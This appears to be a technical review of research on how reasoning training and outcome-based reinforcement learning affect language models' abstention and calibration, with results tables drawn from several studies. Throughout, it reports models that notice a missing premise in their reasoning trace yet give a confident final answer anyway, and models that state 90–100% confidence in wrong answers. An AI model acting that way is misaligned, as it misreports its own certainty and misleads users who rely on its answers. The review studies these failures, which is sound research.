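A model might need to decline to answer for several reasons. The answer may exist but be missing from the model's memory, as with the winner of an obscure award. The question may rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. Or nobody may know the answer, as with the host of the 2050 Olympics.

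A calibrated model could guess the award winner and state 5% confidence. When a question has no right answer, any direct answer is wrong, so the model's confidence should be close to zero. Abstaining and explaining why the question has no right answer is more useful.

Calibration error alone can't show whether a model recognizes questions that are too hard or have no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer 0% confidence. Abstention rates alone aren't enough either, because a model that declines every question also declines the unanswerable ones.

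### Questions the chat model declined

On SimpleQA and FreshQA, Zeng and colleagues counted how many questions each model left unattempted.

| Model size | Chat | Distilled | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 (V3) | – | 81 (R1) |

In the Qwen models, almost all of the drop came from distillation, and reinforcement learning added little. The distilled models started from base models, so they might never have had the chat training that teaches a model to say "I don't know". To check this, Zeng and colleagues tested two models that other developers had distilled from chat models. These declined to answer just as rarely. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unattempted and R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78, compared with 2,492 and 1,107 for the chat models of the same size.

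The chat models' refusals were justified. The next table shows each reasoning model's accuracy on the questions that the chat model of the same size attempted and on those it declined.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy, chat model attempted | Accuracy, chat model declined | ECE, chat model declined | Wrong answers per right answer, chat model declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, distilled | 10.5% | 2.4% | 0.718 | 41 |
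| 14 billion, reinforcement-trained | 10.0% | 2.8% | 0.690 | 35 |
| 32 billion, distilled | 17.5% | 3.7% | 0.717 | 26 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement-trained | 17.1% | 3.2% | 0.653 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 11.4% | 0.371 | 8 |

The reasoning models were three to five times less accurate on the questions the chat models declined, so the chat models were declining harder questions. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model showed little sign of recognising that these questions were harder. Its accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence between 69% and 74% on them, but it was right 2.4% of the time.

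Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call this pattern attempt inflation and argue that it can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 7.3% after distillation, but accuracy barely changed on the questions that both versions attempted. The higher score seems to come mostly from attempting more questions.

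Tu and colleagues take their measurements from Zeng and colleagues, and the two papers share authors, so the measurements don't add independent evidence. They also don't fit the paper's focus on outcome-based reinforcement learning well. Distillation had already reduced the number of unattempted questions by more than 1,000 at 14 billion parameters and more than 2,400 at 32 billion, and reinforcement learning then changed it by only 1 and 13. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that other reasoning-heavy training has similar effects.

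Reasoning training made the models in Zeng and colleagues' study much less likely to decline questions, but turning thinking on has mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results imply that it raised the share of declined questions from 3% to 37% in GPT-5 mini and from 19% to 67% in Qwen3-8B. They also imply that it lowered the share from 55% to 44% in GPT-5 and from 58% to about 30% in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

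### Missing and false premises

Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, and details missing from the question or its context. They made some of the questions by deleting all but the final sentence of mathematics and science problems. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the flaw. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

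The main score is abstention recall, which measures how often the model abstained on questions that called for it. The table gives averages over the datasets. The Tülu 3 rows compare the same model before and after its reinforcement-learning stage.

| Comparison | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
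| Qwen2.5-32B → s1.1-32B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.51 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.66 |

Learning from long reasoning traces cut recall by 20 and 28 points, which average to the paper's headline figure of 24%. Kirichenko and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards degrades abstention, but the drop in Tülu was only 1 or 2 points on average. Tülu's reinforcement learning was only a final step in training a chat model, so this result may be weak evidence about models like R1.

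Part of the large drop may come from how the researchers ended the traces. They added "Final Answer" after s1.1's reasoning, which prompts the model for a definite answer, and used a similar cue for R1-Distill. They found these cues useful for controlling the models, but did not give one to the chat models.

Longer thinking did not consistently increase abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, accuracy on answerable problems rose, but abstention stayed flat on school mathematics problems with the context removed and fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. On science questions without their context, o1's abstention recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high, and it barely changed on two mathematics sets.

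Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied incomplete problems more closely. Let *F*(*P*, *Q*) be the set of valid answers to question *Q* given the premises *P*. A problem lacks a premise *P*ᵢ if

$$|F(P,Q)|=1\quad\text{and}\quad |F(P\setminus\{P_i\},Q)|\neq 1,$$

so that the full problem has exactly one answer, and without that premise it has none or several. They built four sets of such problems:

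- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*)
- 300 elementary word problems, each ending in a question from a different problem
- 582 school mathematics problems with one number removed
- 58 competition problems with one condition removed

The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for more information. The last column gives the average response length in tokens on school problems, first with all the numbers present and then with one removed.

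| Model | Formulas | Mismatched questions | School problems | Competition problems | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 44.0 | 98.3 | 44.0 | 15.4 | 246 → 219 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0 | 88.3 | 24.6 | 5.8 | 519 → 2,302 |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0 | 57.0 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 1,896 → 5,024 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 70.0 | 96.3 | 46.9 | 15.4 | 212 → 202 |
| o3-mini | 76.0 | 93.0 | 23.7 | 11.5 | 384 → 1,516 |
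| o1 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 55.7 | 30.8 | 348 → 838 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 84.3 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 1,226 → 3,246 |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing from the question, while the chat models' responses stayed about the same length. Most of the reasoning models still abstained less often than the chat models. In one example, R1 used thousands of tokens on the question "What is the value of *a*?" and answered 2.

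o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four sets, so reasoning training doesn't have to reduce abstention. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained o1 to show what made the difference.

### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Traces often mention flaws in the question that are left out of the final answer. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a calculus problem asks how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving but omits the ladder's length. The trace from s1.1 contains repeated mentions of the missing length, followed by attempts to work out a plausible length from the answer options. When the researchers gave their judge the traces as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but it also flagged more answerable questions, since traces contain doubts about ordinary problems too.

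Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to measure directly whether models know that a question has no answer. They gave five distilled or hybrid reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable competition-style problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing detail and solved the problem or reasoned in circles until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

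Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed traces at many points and asked the model for its answer. In more than half of the traces that had kept repeating the same reasoning, the model correctly abstained at least once. When they asked it why the question was unanswerable, it often explained correctly.

These tests probably overstate what the models had noticed. Interrupting a model many times gives it many chances to abstain, and asking it to explain why a question is unanswerable reveals that the question is unanswerable. Liu and colleagues' other evidence doesn't have these problems. They trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and by the end of the trace most of the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. The classifiers might partly detect doubts already written in the trace, but even then the information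 was available before the model answered.

Their remedy monitors the trace with such a classifier and steers the model towards abstaining when the classifier detects an unanswerable question. On the competition-style problems, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% in the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. A simpler method, which ends the trace once the model's intermediate answers stop changing, also raised abstention in all five models but lowered accuracy by up to 7 points.

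### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured refusals before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Refusals fell in all four models they trained, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP before training and 8% after. This relative drop is much larger than the one in Tülu, but the measure is stricter. It counts a refusal only if the final answer is exactly "I don't know", so a response that explains the flaw in other words does not count.

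As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these by editing ordinary problems, for example by deleting a key number or making a condition ambiguous. The model being trained received a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

The table compares each model after standard training and after training on the mixture. All the questions in UMWP (mathematics) and SelfAware (general knowledge) are unanswerable. The last two columns give accuracy on answerable mathematics problems.

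| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on SelfAware | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

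Training on unanswerable problems worked for the three larger models, with a modest loss of accuracy. AMC 2023 has only 40 questions, so its drops of 3 to 10 points are uncertain. The smallest model didn't refuse reliably until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Adding too many can hurt accuracy on answerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 0.55 with none to 0.45 when they made up half the training set.

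Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty training data. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had edited and found that about 87% were good. If many of the rest were still answerable, training rewarded the models for refusing problems they could have solved.

The results on SelfAware are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because they refused general-knowledge questions after training only on mathematics. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would also refuse 99% of SelfAware. Testing the models on answerable trivia questions would show whether this had happened.

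### Does less abstention mean less self-knowledge?

A model that rarely abstains may still be able to detect when it is guessing. If training gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, the model gains nothing by abstaining. Many benchmarks also score the two equally. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes, for instance, that the programming benchmark SWE-bench doesn't distinguish faulty code from an admission of uncertainty.

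Much of the evidence fits this objection. Zeng and colleagues asked models for their "best guess", so the reasoning models were arguably following instructions better than the chat models that declined. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when to abstain, both chat and reasoning models abstained more often, without refusing many more answerable questions. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the two instruction-tuned models learned to refuse within about 50 training steps, which suggests that they could already recognise many of the flawed problems.

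The objection explains why the models answer, but not their confidence. A model that guesses because guessing carries no penalty can still give a confidence of only 5%. Zeng and colleagues asked for a confidence score with every answer, and the distilled 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 70% on questions it almost always got wrong. R1 did better, but its mean confidence on the declined questions was still at least 26%, compared with 11% accuracy.

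Liu and colleagues' prompt invited the models to say "I don't know", but four of the five still failed to do so on more than half of the unanswerable problems. On flawed mathematics problems, reasoning models seem to have much of the relevant knowledge but fail to act on it. On questions about obscure facts, the smaller models' confidence gives little sign that they have that knowledge.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

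Hard questions that do have answers also test whether a model recognises its limits. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects. Models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and the benchmark reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

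RMS error squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight than they have in ECE. Because no gap can exceed 1, ECE on the same bins lies between the square of the RMS error and the RMS error. An RMS error of 0.70 corresponds to an ECE between 0.49 and 0.70.

In 2025, Phan and colleagues found RMS errors above 70% for every model they tested. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published later that year, gives the same figure for most models.

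Phan and colleagues rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer, which made the early scores look worse. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, which is perfect calibration. If a benchmark keeps only the 300 questions it got wrong, the same model has a calibration error of 70 points. This selection affects later models less because they weren't used in the filtering. A later model can therefore have a lower error without being any better at judging its own answers.

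Mistakes in the benchmark also inflate the calibration error. If the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) verified only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Across eight models, accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected benchmark. If a model's confidence stays the same and it remains overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE falls by as many points as its accuracy rises.

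The corrections may slightly favour the models. Zhai and colleagues used agreement among several frontier models to help find suspect questions, so the corrected answer key may sometimes contain a mistake that those models share, even though experts made the final decisions.

### Confidence in newer frontier models

Newer models still report high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories as question-answering agents. The models routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 reported a wider spread of confidence levels.

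On questions with no knowable answer, some new models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared fifteen models with one human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of any model, 0.103, and the human scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. On the "unknowable" questions, the models treated their answers as guesses and usually stated 25%, but they were right much more often than that. Part of this underconfidence may come from the questions, since a model that beats chance on them must be getting some information from the wording or the options.

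## Does outcome-based reinforcement learning sharpen or distort uncertainty?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to raise a model's stated confidence. In several experiments it also removed most of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Whether ECE rises or falls depends largely on how much accuracy the training adds. The main exceptions to the rise in confidence are models that had already learned through distillation to write long traces. Further reinforcement learning left their confidence about the same or lowered it.

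### What does a binary reward encourage?

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of correctly guessing the winner of an obscure award. A guess earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours guessing. The average reward is the same whether the model states 5% or 100% confidence in its guess, so any change in stated confidence has to be a side effect of training.

The model often doesn't write a confidence during training. Damani and colleagues, for example, asked their binary-reward model only for reasoning and an answer. At test time, they added the start of a sentence about confidence to the finished response and let the model fill in a number from 0 to 100.

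The reward does act directly on the probabilities of the answers themselves. Take a set of questions that look alike to the model, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A on 60% of its attempts and B on the rest earns

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$$

per attempt, and its answer probabilities are perfectly calibrated. A model that always gives A earns 0.60. Training pushes the first model towards the second, which is right 8 points more often but has an answer probability and a sampling agreement of 1 on questions it gets right 60% of the time. For anyone who reads confidence from probabilities or repeated samples, that is a distortion, even though it is the best policy for accuracy. The model could still say "60%" if someone asked.

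### Does the best policy put everything on one response?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into the objective. For one question *x*, let *π*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model writes the complete response *y*, and let 𝒴⁺ be the set of responses with a correct final answer. The expected reward is

$$J=\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y^+}\pi(y\mid x).$$

According to their proposition, without an entropy term (a bonus for keeping outputs varied), any optimal solution puts probability 1 on a single correct response.

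This claim is too strong, as their own appendix shows. *J* equals 1 whenever all the probability lies on correct responses, however the model spreads it among them. A model that alternates between two correct solutions scores as high as one that always writes the same solution. The proof reaches its conclusion because it relies only on the corners of the set of optimal solutions, where all the probability lies on a single response.

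A model at the optimum wouldn't be overconfident on that question either, since it would always be right. The argument for overconfidence also relies on the claim that if a network learns extreme probabilities on its training questions, it will produce them on similar new questions, where the same answer may be wrong. This claim about how networks generalise is plausible, but the proposition doesn't establish it.

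The path that training takes gives a better reason to expect concentration. Treat each response as a separate option with its own adjustable score *θ*, and let the probabilities be the softmax of the scores. The gradient of the expected reward is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y)-J\bigr).$$

Suppose a model writes one correct solution 30% of the time, another 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, so *J* = 0.4. The score of the first solution rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and that of the second at 0.06. The gap between them grows, and with enough training the first solution gets nearly all the probability. A real network can't adjust responses independently, but Tu and colleagues cite work in which outputs became less varied after this kind of training and converged towards those the pretrained model was already most likely to produce.

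Many developers also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model *π*₀, which Tu and colleagues describe as typical, often together with an entropy bonus. If the penalty is the usual KL divergence with weight *β*, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

This multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so if one correct solution starts out three times as likely as another, it stays three times as likely. A small *β* can still move nearly all the probability onto correct answers.

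Neither Ma and colleagues nor Damani and colleagues applied this penalty in their experiments, so both studies meet that assumption of the proposition, but the assumption of full optimisation doesn't hold. After about 120 training steps, Ma and colleagues' model still got fewer than half of the 2024 AIME problems right.

### Did Qwen3-8B become overconfident?

In the experiment behind the proposition, Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. They trained it on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and tested it on the 2024 AIME. They report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and positive calibration error (PCE) rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

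These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The two PCE values match an average over five mathematics benchmarks in the paper's main results, and come from token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Ma and colleagues define this token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in the response. For a 1,000-token response, a product of 0.98 would require an average token probability of about 0.99998, so they probably used some kind of per-token average instead. Such an average shows how predictable the text is, but nothing ties it to the chance that the answer is right, so its distance from accuracy is hard to interpret.

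They also report results for stated confidence, shown in the next table as averages over the five benchmarks before and after training. The fourth column is accuracy plus ECE.

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

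The PCE and ECE in the first row are inconsistent. PCE adds up only some of the bins that ECE adds up, so it can't be larger, but after training PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. At least one of them must be wrong, and they disagree on whether training improved calibration. The rise in confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 doesn't fit either. Given the accuracy and ECE on the 2024 AIME, mean confidence could be at most 0.74 before training and 0.80 after it for token probabilities, or 0.79 and 0.92 for stated confidence.

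The second row is consistent, and it doesn't show the "calibration degeneration" that Ma and colleagues describe. If the model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence rose by about 5 points while its accuracy rose by 11, so both ECE and PCE fell. But discrimination got worse. AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so stated confidence became barely better than chance at picking out wrong answers.

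Even that result may not carry over to other tasks. In a separate run on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on the newer version of LiveCodeBench. Ma and colleagues don't say which confidence measure these figures use. They also repeated the mathematics training with Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ECE fell in nine of the ten model-benchmark combinations.

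Qwen3-8B had already undergone reinforcement learning, so this experiment measures the effect of adding more. At the start, the model's stated confidence was already high and not very informative.

### The model that always says 100%

Damani and colleagues used a binary reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no earlier reinforcement learning, on HotpotQA. The trained model had 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC if it always claimed 100% confidence. A histogram shows that almost all of the trained model's answers had between 90% and 100% confidence.

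The 63.0% comes from questions that still had all their evidence. On new questions with paragraphs missing, like those in training, accuracy was 46.0% and ECE was 0.54. These still add up to 1.00, so the missing evidence had no visible effect on the model's stated confidence. One such question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born Frenchman. The untrained model wrote that the text didn't give his nationality and guessed "Italian" from where his films were made, with 80% confidence. The trained model wrote that he was an American actor.

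The next table compares models before and after binary-reward training. It also covers a version trained on mathematics and two other starting models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The fifth column is accuracy plus ECE, capped at 1.

| Starting model and training data | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
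| | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| | Six other datasets | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
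| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| | Six other datasets | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

The first model's ECE fell by 0.16 on HotpotQA and rose by 0.06 on the other datasets. The upper limit on its mean confidence rose by 7 points in both cases. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which more than offset the rise in confidence, but barely changed on the other datasets. A single shift in confidence towards 100% therefore explains both results. Damani and colleagues describe binary-reward training as harmful to calibration, but this model's ECE worsened only outside the training domain.

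Across all eight rows, the limit on mean confidence rose by 3 to 7 points. All of the models started above 90%, so they had little room to rise. Their AUROCs started between 0.53 and 0.59, so they also had little discrimination to lose, which makes the final score of 0.50 weaker evidence of damage than it appears. Qwen3-8B, which had already undergone some reinforcement learning, changed least.

Easy questions can hide overconfidence. The HotpotQA-trained model answered 90.8% of a commonsense benchmark correctly, so its near-constant certainty gave an ECE of only 0.09. Damani and colleagues call this low ECE a spurious effect of uniformly inflated confidence. On the competition-style problems of MATH-500, the same model's confidence stayed close to 100%, but its accuracy was 38.6%, 8 points lower than before training, and its ECE was 0.61.

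### Does the model lose the information, or stop reporting it?

A model that always reports 100% confidence might still produce other signals that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The HotpotQA model's answer-token probabilities did so with an AUROC of 0.72. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and found that, outside its training domain, the binary-reward model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. The variation in its answers indicated uncertainty, even though its reported confidence in each was near 100%.

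They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to read the question and the finished response and predict whether the answer was right. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, compared with 0.47 for stated confidence, and 0.66 on HotpotQA. A model that large has knowledge of its own, so the result doesn't prove that the first model had information about whether its answer was right. A linear probe of the first model's final layer scored lower, at 0.65 on mathematics and 0.55 on HotpotQA. Outside the training domains, both methods fell to between 0.53 and 0.58.

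Ma and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a similar test. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.575 on the trained Qwen3-8B, and they infer that reinforcement learning distorted the model's internal representations too badly for any later correction to work. But the classifier's only inputs were the log-probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens, so it did not test those representations directly. Their simpler token-probability score reached 0.749 on the same model, which suggests that the classifier was poor and that useful information was still available.

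In these experiments, the training seems to have harmed the model's reports of its confidence more than it harmed what others can learn from its probabilities and text.

### When the outcome itself is random

Some overconfidence comes from the training algorithm. In a group of attempts at the same question, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind R1-Zero, gives attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the score

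$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)+\epsilon},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group and *ε* is a small constant. Attempts with positive scores become more likely.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that dividing by the standard deviation produces overconfidence when a model predicts random events. Their models stated a probability *p̂* that an event would happen and received a reward of log *p̂* if it did and log(1 − *p̂*) if it didn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability maximizes the expected reward.

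To see what goes wrong, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and, in a group of two attempts, the model predicts 0.7 on one and 0.9 on the other.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Score of 0.9, without dividing | Score of 0.9, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −1.204 | −2.303 | −0.549 | −1 |
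| Average | | | −0.077 | +0.40 |

Without the division, predicting 0.9 loses on average, because its rare failures lose much more than its frequent successes gain. The division makes every win and every loss the same size, so only the frequency of winning counts. As a result, 0.9 beats 0.7, and 0.99 would beat 0.9.

Larger groups behave in a similar way. With *σ*₁ the typical spread of rewards in a group when the event happens and *σ*₀ the spread when it doesn't, the expected GRPO score is approximately

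$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr)+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr),$$

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average rewards under each outcome. Without the two spreads this would be the correct score. As the model's predictions gather above 0.5, *σ*₀ becomes larger than *σ*₁, and the penalty for overconfidence shrinks. This makes higher predictions more common, which raises *σ*₀ further. Bereket and Leskovec found this feedback loop in simulations with the log reward, and the same bias in the scores when they used the Brier score as the reward.

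They compared GRPO with three alternatives. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second model to estimate the expected reward and subtracts that estimate from the actual reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. The third alternative was GRPO without the division. In the first test, a tiny model only had to pick a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each of 10,000 made-up questions. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a "yes". In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a given gene would strongly change a pattern of gene activity in human cells, with rewards taken from real CRISPR experiments.

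| Algorithm | ECE, made-up data | AUROC, made-up data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Here ECE compares the stated probability with how often the event happened. On the synthetic data, GRPO learned to output 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every other. That strategy would have an ECE of about 0.24 if the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which matches the measured value. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was the same for all four algorithms on the synthetic data and within a point on the gene experiments, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Tracking reward would have revealed it, since GRPO's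 reward on held-out validation questions in the gene data started to fall early in training.

This demonstration is convincing because one change to the algorithm switches the overconfidence on and off in both tests. But it applies to graded rewards for probabilities. Ma and colleagues cite it as evidence that outcome-based reinforcement learning harms calibration, although none of the experiments used a reward for correct answers. With a binary reward and a fixed answer key, the division rescales all the attempts at a question equally, so it can't change which answers are reinforced. Even if the key were chosen at random from two possible answers, the spread of rewards in the group would be the same whichever was right, so the imbalance between *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ wouldn't arise.

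The division can't explain why the model always says 100% either, because Damani and colleagues removed it from their version of GRPO. The division matters most to developers who want to reward a model for stating good probabilities, since in standard GRPO it can undo the effect of a well-chosen reward.

### Why did calibration improve in other reasoning models?

Zeng and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning to distilled models lowered the ECE of stated confidence in all eight of their comparisons on reasoning benchmarks. Part of the disagreement with findings of calibration loss is only apparent, because here too the drop in ECE partly reflects higher accuracy. The table shows the highest possible mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) before and after reinforcement learning.

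| Benchmark | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.70 |
| GPQA | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.84 → 0.81 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| LiveBench puzzles | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.89 → 0.92 |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the limit moved by no more than a point on any benchmark. Higher accuracy can therefore explain the whole fall in ECE, and Zeng and colleagues have little basis for their suggestion that reinforcement learning made this model better at judging itself. For the 32-billion-parameter model, confidence seems to have fallen on three of the four benchmarks, by a lot on AIME and by about 3 points on the two science sets.

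The results still conflict somewhat. Damani and colleagues saw the limit on confidence rise in every test, and Ma and colleagues saw stated confidence rise by about 5 points. In the distilled models, confidence stayed level or fell, although there was plenty of room above 80% for it to rise.

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks doesn't explain this. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, so the science questions were outside their training domain. Their accuracy on those questions rose by only 1 to 2 points, much like the HotpotQA model's accuracy on other datasets, but they didn't become more confident. Reinforcement learning also slightly lowered ECE on SimpleQA, whose questions about obscure facts are even further from code and mathematics.

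The starting model is a better candidate explanation for the difference. Distilled models have learned to write long traces with alternatives and second thoughts, and Yoon and colleagues' editing experiments suggest that these passages lower stated confidence. The models in the other two studies had much less room to express doubt. The HotpotQA model averaged 92 tokens per response on its own benchmark and 142 on the other datasets. Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off and a limit of 3,000 tokens in training, whereas Zeng and colleagues allowed 32,000. Reinforcement learning may do less harm to stated confidence when the model has a long trace to draw on, but none of these experiments varies trace length and training separately.

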